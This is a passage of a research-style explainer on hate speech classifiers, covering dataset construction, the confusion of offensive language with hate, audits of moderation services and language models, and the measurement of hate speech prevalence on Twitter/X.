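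The search terms also affect how many posts fall into each class. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages, mostly with keywords, and had native speakers label them. One keyword was "aboki", which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Most Hausa tweets in a pilot round were neutral because the keywords had several meanings, so the team asked annotators to pick out likely hateful or abusive tweets before the main labelling. The final Igbo collection has 251 hateful and 3,510 abusive tweets, while the Amharic one has 2,246 hateful and 1,353 abusive. These differences may be due as much to the search as to the people who speak the languages.

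#### Unequal classes

The Davidson collection has about 13 offensive tweets for every hateful one. If a tweet contains only words that are equally common in both classes, guessing "offensive" will be right about 13 times out of 14. A classifier that minimises its total errors will therefore assign most borderline cases to the larger class, which helps explain why RoBERTa labelled so many hateful tweets as offensive. Most false alarms (offensive tweets labelled as hateful) also come from the larger class, so the imbalance can lower both recall and precision.

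#### Missing contrasts

Kim also tested what happens when a classifier never sees offensive tweets in training. The table compares four arrangements, where "clean" means neither hateful nor offensive:

| Classes in training | Tweets in the test | Precision for hate speech | Recall for hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, offensive, clean | All | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Hateful, everything else | All | 0.42 | 0.46 |
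| Hateful, clean | Hateful and clean only | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Hateful, clean | All | 0.08 | 0.87 |

The classifier appeared excellent when neither the training data nor the test data included offensive tweets. When offensive tweets were added only to the test data, it labelled 81% of them as hate speech. It had apparently learned to separate abusive-sounding tweets from harmless ones, which was all that its training required. It mattered that the training data included offensive tweets as examples of something other than hate speech, but giving them their own label made little difference, as the first two rows show.

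Developers still build training sets that don't clearly separate hateful from offensive language. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) combined ten collections to train a moderation model called SafePhi. They put both the hateful and the offensive Davidson tweets in one "unsafe" class. A second collection, of Reddit comments containing slurs, is 98% "unsafe", and that class includes harmless words that only look like slurs. SafePhi's macro-F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Llama Guard.

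A platform that wants to remove all coarse language could reasonably use such labels. But a model scores higher on them if it treats profanity and hatred alike, and SafePhi had the advantage of training on the same collections. The dataset keeps the original classes as subcategories, so researchers could test whether SafePhi can separate them.

### Words that name groups

A classifier can also learn that the name of a group is a sign of abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, noticed this at Jigsaw when an early toxicity model gave a high score to "I am a gay man". They had trained the model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, in which some identity words were much more common in toxic comments:

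| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

In Dixon and colleagues' test set, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If the share in the training data was similar, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (six times 9.6%). A model that raised its toxicity score whenever the word appeared would often have been right about these comments, but it would also have raised the scores of gay people's comments about themselves. The team explains that with too few harmless examples, the model gets no error signal that would force it to distinguish harmless uses of the word from toxic ones.

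To remedy this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected words, so that each word's balance of toxic and non-toxic text matched that of the whole collection. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. They didn't need to label the passages, since encyclopedia articles are rarely toxic. Of 1,000 checked, 99.5% were non-toxic.

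The team tested the result on 77,000 short sentences they made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ...". They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On these sentences, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. On ordinary comments, AUC barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

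The remedy therefore removed about a sixth of the ranking errors with almost no downside. The gain is real but limited, and template sentences are much simpler than most comments. The method also depends on knowing which words to balance, so a classifier can still learn other shortcuts, such as words for a religion's holy places or the name of a country.

Dixon and colleagues measured toxicity, but the problem is probably worse for hate speech classifiers. An attack on a group usually has to refer to that group, so hateful posts will tend to contain identity words even in a carefully built dataset.

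### HateCheck and paired tests

An overall F1 score does not show which shortcut a classifier uses, so *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) divides 3,728 sentences into 29 small tests. Eighteen cover different expressions of hate, and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble them. The tests draw on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups.

Many of the sentences come in near-identical pairs. "I hate immigrants" is hateful and "I love immigrants" is not, so a classifier that relies on the word "immigrants" will misclassify one of them. Separate tests for slurs and profanity show which of the two causes an error. Other harmless cases include abuse aimed at objects ("All cocktails like these are vile") and words that only look like slurs.

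Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on neural networks trained on existing hate speech datasets and on two commercial services, including Perspective. According to a later summary in *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), Perspective had fewer weaknesses than the trained networks and, unlike them, showed no systematic bias against particular groups. Perspective still had serious trouble with counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and negated hate, such as the statement that no member of a group deserves to die.

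These results are for systems from 2020, and newer models may have been trained on the published test sentences. The test design has lasted better than the scores, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten more languages. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

HateCheck labels sentences only as hateful or not, so it can't show whether a classifier separates hateful, offensive and clean text. Kim and two colleagues relabelled parts of it with these three classes. On the new version, the most common error of the RoBERTa model trained on Davidson's tweets was labelling hateful sentences as clean. On Davidson's tweets, it had usually labelled hateful ones as offensive. The difference is probably because many hateful HateCheck sentences lack the slurs and insults that marked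 hate speech in the training data.

### Removing and adding swear words

A more direct way to find out whether swearing affects a classifier is to change the swearing and leave everything else alone. Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, did this in a paper from March 2026. They sorted HateCheck's English sentences by whether they were hateful and whether they were profane, then made three kinds of change:

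| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Hide the swear word | "The [blank] train is late again." |
| Replace it with a label | "The [profanity] train is late again." |
| Add a swear word to a clean sentence | "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve. F\*\*\*." |

They tested Perspective, the guard model Llama Guard 3, and four open language models: Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen 3. The language models were small by current standards, with between 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

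Hiding the swear words made the models much more accurate on harmless profane sentences, often close to perfect, so swearing alone had caused many of the false alarms. Adding a swear word to harmless clean sentences made accuracy fall sharply across the models. Since nothing else in the sentences changed, these results are strong evidence that swearing can turn a "not hateful" answer into a "hateful" one.

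Adding a swear word to clean hateful sentences made little difference to the language models' answers, but hiding the profanity in profane hateful sentences lowered accuracy for every system, most of all for Perspective. This drop suggests that the systems depend on profanity, but it is weaker evidence than the results for harmless sentences, because the profane hateful group seems to include slurs, and a sentence may stop being hateful once its slur is hidden. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a word can change the correct answer.

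Replacing the word with the label "profanity" caused much smaller drops than hiding it. The systems apparently relied on the presence of an obscene word rather than on the specific word.

#### Larger models and guard models

Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when the team added swear words to harmless sentences. Asking the larger models to reason before answering reduced these errors, but it often made the smaller ones worse. The reasoning prompt may have contributed, because it had the models check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful. The team tested only a few models, and even the larger ones were small, so the effect of size could also reflect other differences between model families.

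On HateCheck, Llama Guard 3 was the most accurate system on harmless profane sentences and the least affected when Ye and colleagues added swearing to harmless clean ones. They suggest that its specialised safety training taught it to distinguish profanity from hatred.

That explanation has trouble with their second dataset, REACT, which contains texts in several languages about groups such as LGBTQ people, Russian speakers and war victims. The team did not edit these texts. The table shows the average share that each system classified correctly without being given examples:

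| System | Hateful, not profane | Hateful, profane | Not hateful, profane | Not hateful, not profane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 13% | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 57% | 81% | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 64% | 80% | 88% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 74% | 90% | 77% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 77% | 96% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 77% | 97% |
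| Agreement between two annotators | 92% | 95% | 86% | 96% |

Llama Guard 3 had an advantage on short English test sentences, but not here. It flagged 23% of the harmless profane texts, and no system in the table flagged more. It also missed 42% of the hateful texts without profanity.

Perspective missed 87% of the hateful texts without profanity but only 40% of those with it. The profane texts may also have been more openly hostile in other ways, so swear words may not explain all of the difference. Perspective rarely flagged harmless swearing, but this is less impressive given that it flagged few texts of any kind.

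A model can appear better at finding implicit hate simply because it labels more texts as hateful. The larger of the two Qwen models caught more hate speech of both kinds than the smaller one, but also flagged more harmless profanity. Giving the smaller Qwen a few labelled examples had a similar effect. It then caught 85% of the hateful texts without profanity, up from 64%, but its accuracy on harmless profane texts fell from 88% to 72%. Only the larger Qwen improved on both when given examples.

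### Errors in commercial services

Websites that do not build their own classifier can pay a cloud company for one. Hartmann and colleagues audited five such services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. The table compares results on HateXplain's short and often explicit posts with those on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection in which the hate is mostly implicit:

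| Service | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

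All five classifiers flagged more harmless texts in the explicit collection and missed more hateful ones in the implicit collection. The 33% miss rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen is doubtful, because its reported accuracy of 70% implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

The comparison may also exaggerate how often the services mistook offence for hate. Several of them give separate scores for hate, insults and profanity. The auditors chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. If these included insults, a service could correctly identify an insult and still be counted as having found hate speech.

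To find out what caused the errors, two of the auditors read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses from the two collections. They had the help of SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words and calculates how much each word contributes to the score. The table gives the range across the five services:

| Apparent cause of a false alarm | Share of each service's false alarms |
|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 6–27% |
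| Descriptive statement | 9–35% |
| Slur in a harmless use | 5–23% |
| Counterspeech | 6–9% |
| Dialect | 1–7% |
| Profanity in a harmless use | 2–6% |

Ordinary swearing caused few of the errors, and the names of groups often caused more. This is consistent with the experiments that added swear words, because those measured the effect of profanity when it is present. The audit's figures also depend on how much harmless swearing the two collections contain, so the order might be different for a football forum.

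Perspective had the smallest share of false alarms from neutral mentions of groups, at 6%. This may be because Jigsaw had been working on that problem since Dixon and colleagues' study, but the audit did not test this. In 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms, the auditors thought the text was hateful and the dataset's label was wrong.

Implicit hate accounted for 19–28% of the hateful texts that the services missed, and unusual names for a group caused another 8–15%. The services also missed hateful texts because they contained pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health", much as "wish" and "well" lower the score of the post about Catholics in the invented model.

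The auditors tested group names separately by swapping them within a sentence. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Replacing "gay" with "straight" lowered the score by 0.24 on average. Words for Latino people, however, often scored lower than words for white people. The auditors suspect that the services' training data contained too few attacks on Latino people. If so, the low scores would mean that Latino people are less protected from hate speech.

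The most extreme result came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless. A moderator who relied on it would remove almost all the harmless texts along with the hateful ones.

### When models disagree

The same post may get a different result if a platform changes its moderation system. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of 55 hateful phrases, sometimes followed by a call for action. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

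Those averages are hard to compare because the systems use different scales. A language model was rating hatefulness, while Perspective was scoring toxicity. It is more informative to see how each system's score changes when only the target changes:

| System | Attacks on Christians | Attacks on "woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
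| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Mistral moderation | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Religion is a protected characteristic under nearly every definition of hate speech, but being "woke" is not. OpenAI's service gave the same phrases much lower scores when they attacked woke people, as a definition based on protected characteristics requires. Mistral's scores hardly changed, which suggests that it was responding to the hostile phrase rather than to the characteristic being attacked. That would be correct for a toxicity classifier, but in a hate speech classifier it is another way of confusing offensive language with hate.

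Some of this disagreement is therefore about definitions, and two systems can disagree without either being faulty. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see what each one treated as hate speech by default. A platform that wrote its own policy into the prompt might get more similar answers from different models, although supplying definitions has had mixed results in other experiments.

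The systems also differed over slurs in friendly sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a sentence of the form "All [slur] are great people" as harmful, while other systems seemed to give more weight to its positive tone. Neither answer is obviously wrong, because the sentence praises the group but calls it by a demeaning name.

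Small language models can be much worse at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked four open models whether each hateful or offensive tweet in the Davidson collection was hate speech. The models answered while playing various personality types, and for most of these types, nearly all the models disagreed with the human labels more than 70% of the time. Only about 7% of the 20,620 tweets were labelled hateful, so a model that disagreed this often must have called at least two thirds of the offensive tweets hate speech, even if it also got every hateful tweet wrong.

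This test is unusual because the models were instructed to take on personalities. Qwen 2.5 leaned towards "yes" for every tweet when assigned one personality type, and gave a different answer for 63% of the tweets when assigned another. Some of the models' disagreements with the annotators may also be correct, because the annotators had labelled many tweets with sexist slurs as merely offensive. But that is unlikely to justify leaning towards "yes" for every tweet.

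Stronger models do better, but even GPT-6 Sol raised many false alarms on HateXplain in 2026 tests by Paschalides and colleagues. They counted all false alarms together, so their results do not show how often profanity caused them. Adding and removing profanity, as Ye and colleagues did with smaller models, would show this.

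## Estimating how much hate speech there is

Researchers and platforms can estimate the prevalence of hate speech, its share of all posts, by running a classifier over many posts and calculating the share it flags. This estimate is correct only if the classifier wrongly flags as many posts as it misses. That is hard to rely on because classifiers often mistake offensive posts for hateful ones, and offensive posts are far more common.

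### One day on Twitter

Most hate speech datasets are of little use for estimating prevalence, because their creators searched for hateful posts. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random samples of the roughly 375 million tweets, excluding retweets, posted in the 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022. It has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

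Three annotators judged each tweet, following detailed guidelines. They first practised on other posts until their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, reached 0.7. They labelled a tweet hateful if it promoted violence against people, or attacked, abused or threatened them, because of a perceived group characteristic. They labelled other insults, threats and swearing as offensive, and everything else as neutral.

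On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and the share was below 2% in every sample. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by ratios ranging from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

Even at these low rates, people could encounter hate speech often, as two thirds of social media users said they did in a UNESCO survey that Tonneau and colleagues cite. At a prevalence of 0.7%, someone who reads 100 random tweets a day would see about five hateful ones a week. Tonneau and colleagues also suggest that recommendation algorithms may show people more hate than a random sample contains.

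The estimates cover only text, on one platform, on one day. The tweets were collected about ten minutes after posting, so Twitter had little time to remove any. Sampling error is a bigger problem for some countries. The Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.2%. The paper also gives 430 hateful tweets for India, which would be 2.2% of the sample rather than the 1.7% it reports.

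#### How well classifiers found the hate

The team tested Perspective's identity attack score, two small language models (Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters) and open-source hate speech classifiers. For each language or country, they used up to five of the most downloaded classifiers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of August 2024. The English ones included a network trained on HateXplain and a RoBERTa model from Facebook. There were no open-source classifiers for Kenya.

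Average precision across the systems was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's short test sentences. Part of this gap is due to differences in how common hateful texts are in each dataset, because a system that ranked texts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share that are hateful. That share is about 0.7% for the tweets but more than half for HateCheck. On the tweets, the systems were therefore much better than chance, but still poor at picking out hateful posts from an ordinary day.

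Results also varied greatly between samples:

| Sample | Hateful tweets | Best average precision | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% | Perspective |
| German | 1.0% | 19.3% | Open-source classifier |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% | Perspective |
| English (worldwide) | 0.4% | 10.1% | Perspective |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% | Open-source classifier |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 11.1% | Perspective |
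| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% | Perspective |

The best system did much better in Nigeria than in the United States, even though hate was more common in the United States, so rarity does not fully explain performance. The Nigerian classifier's developers had used partly the same definition and instructions as the HateDay annotators. Tonneau and colleagues found that average precision was higher where the groups covered by existing datasets resembled the groups that people actually attacked (correlation 0.76). More labelled data made no significant difference. Both findings rest on only 12 samples.

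Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms. On average, they made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets from the best system for each sample. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, US and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Many high-scoring neutral tweets quoted or mentioned hate speech, and others were replies that might have been hateful but could not be judged without the preceding message.

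None of the best-performing systems had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold. To catch more than 80% of the hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10% of everything posted. If they read only the 1% with the highest scores, they would find 20–40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. Platforms can do better with private models, user reports and account histories, which the team did not have.

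### How offensive posts change the count

The share of posts that a classifier flags has three parts:

flagged share = hateful share × recall + offensive share × false-positive rate for offensive posts + neutral share × false-positive rate for neutral posts

Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 700 are hateful and 7,000 are offensive. The classifier in the table below catches 61% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the offensive ones, as Davidson and colleagues' classifier did on their tweets. It also flags 0.1% of the neutral posts. These rates are illustrative, and real ones vary between platforms. The last two columns show what happens if the number of offensive posts doubles while the total stays the same:

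| Class | Posts | Share flagged | Flags | Posts after offence doubles | Flags after offence doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 700 | 61% | 427 | 700 | 427 |
| Offensive | 7,000 | 5% | 350 | 14,000 | 700 |
| Neutral | 92,300 | 0.1% | 92 | 85,300 | 85 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 869 | 100,000 | 1,212 |

At first, the classifier flags 0.87% of posts as hate speech, which is not far from the true rate of 0.7%, although fewer than half of its flags are correct. After the change, it flags 1.21%, an increase of 39%, even though the amount of hate speech is the same.

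An increase in hate speech could produce the same 39% rise in flags. If offensive posts stayed at 7,000, hateful posts would have to increase by about 80%, from 700 to 1,263. Someone who sees only the number of flags can't tell which happened.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. With these rates, the classifier would flag about 0.74 hateful or offensive posts for each truly hateful one in French, where the ratio of offensive to hateful tweets is 2.5 to 1. In Portuguese, where the ratio is 19 to 1, it would flag 1.56. If two countries had the same amount of hate speech, one could therefore appear to have twice as much as the other because its people swear or insult each other more.

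The false-positive rate for neutral posts also matters because there are so many of them. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the classifier would flag 923 neutral posts, and the first estimate would be 1.7%, more than twice the true figure. The estimate would be this far off even though a 1% rate might seem excellent in an ordinary test.

### How the definition changes the count

The prevalence of hate speech depends on which groups the definition covers, so even perfect labels would not produce a single correct figure. The HateDay guidelines include hate based on political affiliation, so annotators labelled a German tweet calling the Greens vermin as hateful. In the German sample, 66% of the hate targeted political groups. Excluding political groups from the definition would reduce the German rate from 1.0% to about 0.34%, or slightly more if some of those tweets also attacked people for a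 protected characteristic.

The tweets would still be insulting, so most would presumably move to the offensive class. Comparisons between languages would also change, because the Arabic sample contained no political hate and its rate would stay the same.

The definition of hate speech also affects the test scores. Political hate was overrepresented among the tweets that the best systems missed in 10 of the 12 samples. Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of political examples in existing datasets. But many of those datasets leave political affiliation out of their definitions, so a system trained on them may be correct, under those definitions, not to flag attacks that HateDay's annotators counted as hate.

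### Toxicity scores as evidence about hate

Researchers have often used toxicity scores to measure hate speech, although the two concepts differ. Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by use. Of these, 18 were critiques of how people used Perspective. Another 83 treated it mainly as a system to test or compare with others, while 140 used it as a tool:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
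| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering text before training language models | 29 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |

Some researchers used the toxicity score to study toxicity, as Jigsaw intended. Others used the identity attack score as a stand-in for hate speech and usually acknowledged the difference, as Tonneau and colleagues did. A third group used toxicity scores to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, and did not mention the mismatch. Hartmann and colleagues consider this the most serious problem, but they don't report how many papers had it.

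The HateDay figures suggest how large the error could be. In a collection with 700 hateful and 7,000 offensive posts per 100,000, a program that perfectly identified both kinds would flag 7.7% of all posts, eleven times the share that are hateful. A toxicity classifier might flag fewer, because some of the offensive posts contain only friendly swearing, but most of the posts it flagged would still not be hateful.

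Toxicity scores could still track changes in hate speech if the ratio of hateful to other toxic posts stayed the same. A researcher would have to check that with human labels, because an election or a football tournament might easily increase insults more than attacks on protected groups.

#### When the classifier changes

A trend in toxicity scores can also come from a change in the classifier. After Jigsaw retrained Perspective, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection, and the retrained classifier labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark.

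Jigsaw had a good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language change, and the new scores may well have been more accurate. But users could not keep an older version, and Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, where it said it could not announce all of them. A researcher who scored each year's posts as they appeared might have mistaken a change in the model for a fall in toxicity. The effect on ordinary posts could be larger or smaller, because RealToxicityPrompts contains many more toxic texts than most discussions do.

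Scoring all the posts again with one version avoids this problem, although that version may not be equally accurate for old and new posts.

### Did hate speech increase on Twitter after October 2022?

Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, on 27 October 2022. Outside researchers reported large increases in hate speech, while the company reported a decrease. They were measuring different things:

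| Who measured | What they counted | How they identified hate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Tweets and retweets | Listed slurs, in any context | Use of the n-word at three times its 2022 average |
| Hickey and colleagues, 2025 study | Posts and reposts | Listed terms and a high toxicity score | About 50% more per week |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Antisemitic tweets | Listed terms and a combination of classifiers | 105% more |
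| Twitter | Views of hateful tweets | Unpublished method | 30% fewer |
| Sprinklr | Views of hateful tweets | Listed slurs and a model that considers context | 0.003% of views, with no figure from before the purchase |

#### Counting slurs

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at nearly 80,000 English tweets and retweets that contained one of several slurs. Fortune (2022) reported that the group found the n-word more than 26,000 times in the week after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Use of a slur for trans people was 53% above its average for the year, and use of one for gay men was 39% above.

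These figures include reclaimed uses, quotations and complaints about racism. News of the purchase could have increased all three, since many people were discussing whether Twitter would now allow slurs.

#### Adding a toxicity filter

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, tried to exclude harmless uses of hate words. They collected distinctive words from hateful Reddit communities, had three people rate them, and kept 49. They then gathered tweets containing these words from five random five-minute periods each day in 2022. They counted a tweet as hateful if Perspective scored its toxicity above 0.7. To exclude pornography, they removed tweets that scored above 0.3 for sexually explicit content.

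Hateful tweets increased sharply after the purchase, while tweets containing the common word "thing" stayed fairly stable. The increase remained when the team changed or removed the thresholds. In a separate analysis of 195 users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November, the proportion of hate speech in their tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase. That figure may exaggerate the change, because users chosen for posting hate during a surge will include many who were unusually hateful at that time.

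In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to June 2023. They dropped one word from the list, a slur about intelligence, because people often used it as a hostile insult that did not target an identity group. The earlier method had shown an increase of about 100%. With the shorter list and longer period, the increase was about 50%, from an estimated 2,179 posts a week to 3,246. The team thinks dropping the word probably explains part of the difference, which suggests that counting offensive language can inflate estimates of hate speech.

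General activity rose by only 8% over the same period, so more posting overall cannot explain the increase. The rise differed by type of slur:

| Posts containing | Per week before the purchase | Per week after the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-gay slur | 1,310 | 1,737 |
| N-word | 579 | 822 |
| Anti-trans slur | 115 | 418 |

The weekly figures are projections from a few minutes of data a day, so an estimate of 2,179 posts corresponds to about 38 posts that the team collected. They collected around 3,000 hateful posts in total, enough to detect a change of this size but not to measure small changes. A controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a trans woman caused the largest spike, in April 2023. Without the highest week, the overall increase was still 44%.

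#### Could offensive posts explain the increase?

Hickey and colleagues read 100 random posts before applying the toxicity filter and judged 44 of them clearly harmful. After filtering, 91 of 100 were clearly harmful. The remaining posts were mostly counterspeech, reclaimed slurs or pornography.

This check makes it unlikely that false alarms produced the whole increase. If the number of hateful posts had stayed the same, at least a third of the flagged posts after the purchase would have had to be harmless, but the team found 9 harmless posts in 100 across the whole period. It would have been better to check the posts from before and after the purchase separately, with readers who did not know the dates.

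Some of the results still depend on where the line between hateful and offensive is drawn. Replacing the toxicity score with Perspective's identity attack score also gave an overall increase of about 50%. But when the team also left out reposts, the increase in posts with the anti-gay slur was no longer significant. Many of these posts consisted of a username followed by the slur, which Perspective scored as toxic but not as an identity attack. Hickey and colleagues argue that such an insult reinforces homophobia even when nobody's sexuality is at issue. A definition that requires an attack based on the target's own characteristics might exclude this kind of insult.

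The method also misses hate speech that uses none of the listed words. If some users switched from coded language to open slurs because they expected weaker moderation, the count would rise even if the total amount of hate speech did not. The study is good evidence that openly hateful slurs became more common in English, but weaker evidence that hate speech as a whole did.

It also does not show that Musk's policies caused the change. The increase began just before the purchase, perhaps because users expected looser rules, and a US election followed soon after.

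A study of antisemitism by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that researches extremism, also found an increase. Its researchers collected more than a million tweets containing any of 119 words and phrases, then combined 22 published classifiers to find those that were "plausibly antisemitic". After the purchase, the weekly average rose 105% to 12,762, according to a Fortune article (2023) by one of the researchers. This method relies on more than the presence of a slur, but it covers attacks on only one group, and the 22 classifiers may share some errors.

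#### The company's figures

Twitter counted impressions, or how many times people saw hateful tweets, rather than the number of hateful tweets. It estimated that hate speech accounted for 0.012% of English-language impressions from January to May 2023, while Sprinklr, a software company working with it, estimated 0.003%. According to the statement in BestMediaInfo's *More than 99% of content users and advertisers see on our platform* (2023), hate speech impressions were also 30% lower than before Elon Musk bought Twitter. PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech is 30 per cent lower since Elon Musk* (2023) attributes the 30% figure to Sprinklr, but the wording of the statement suggests that Twitter made the estimate itself.

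Impressions are a reasonable measure, since a post that nobody sees is unlikely to do much harm. But Twitter did not publish the data or explain how it identified hate speech. According to The Hindu, it told the public only that its definition was broader than Sprinklr's.

Sprinklr searched English tweets from January and February 2023 for 300 slurs and found about 550,000 tweets containing at least one. A model then labelled tweets "toxic" if they demeaned an individual, attacked a protected category or dehumanised a marginalised group. It labelled about 15% of the tweets toxic, according to Social Media Today. Sprinklr described the rest as mostly harmless, such as reclaimed slurs and casual greetings.

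Sprinklr's 15% is much lower than the 44% that Hickey and colleagues found before filtering. The two figures may not conflict, because Hickey and colleagues had kept only words that their annotators considered strongly hateful. Sprinklr's definition also includes attacks on individuals that have nothing to do with a group, which most definitions of hate speech exclude.

The larger problem is that the search covered only a list of slurs. A user note in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) objected that much hate speech contains no slurs and that Twitter had not published the list. The analysis also ignored images and symbols. It therefore cannot support a claim about all hate speech. Because it began in January 2023, it also cannot show whether slurs had become more or less common since the purchase.

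Sprinklr's figures imply more hateful posts than Hickey and colleagues counted. Fifteen percent of 550,000 is 82,500 tweets in two months, or nearly 10,000 a week, about three times their estimate for the period after the purchase. The longer word list and the different definition could explain this. Both methods count only part of the hate on the platform, so neither gives the total.

The 0.003% is also less than a hundredth of the 0.4% of English tweets that annotators labelled hateful in HateDay. Both figures could be accurate because they measure different things. The HateDay figure is a share of tweets rather than impressions, includes political hate and does not require a slur.

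#### Could both sides be right?

Hateful posts can increase while people see fewer of them. If the number of hateful posts rose by 50% and their total impressions fell by 30%, the average hateful post would get about 53% fewer impressions. Twitter said it was limiting the reach of such posts, so this is possible.

The available evidence does little to support a fall of that size. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes, which correlated with views at 0.61 in 2023. Hateful posts averaged 2.4 likes before the purchase and 2.7 after it. Total weekly likes on hateful posts rose 70%.

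Likes are an imperfect substitute for views, since a post can reach fewer people but get more likes. The comparison with ordinary posts is also uncertain, because the paper gives the increase in their weekly likes as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while the averages it reports imply 32%. Twitter could settle the matter by releasing view counts for a random sample of posts from before and after the purchase.

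In July 2023, Twitter announced that more than 99.99% of impressions came from "healthy" content, which it defined as content that did not break its rules, Social Media Today reported. This percentage depends on what the rules prohibit. Three months earlier, the company had removed protections for trans people from its hateful conduct policy. Posts that the old policy prohibited could then count as healthy, so the percentage could rise without any change in what people saw.

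### Correcting a classifier's count

If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of error, they can correct its count. They have people label a small random sample, compare those labels with the classifier's, and estimate its recall and false-positive rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this approach to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit when another model does most of the judging. They tried it on Jigsaw's comments and hate speech data, among others. The underlying relationship applies to any classifier:

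flagged share = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × prevalence

Here the false-positive rate covers all non-hateful posts, whether offensive or neutral. Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

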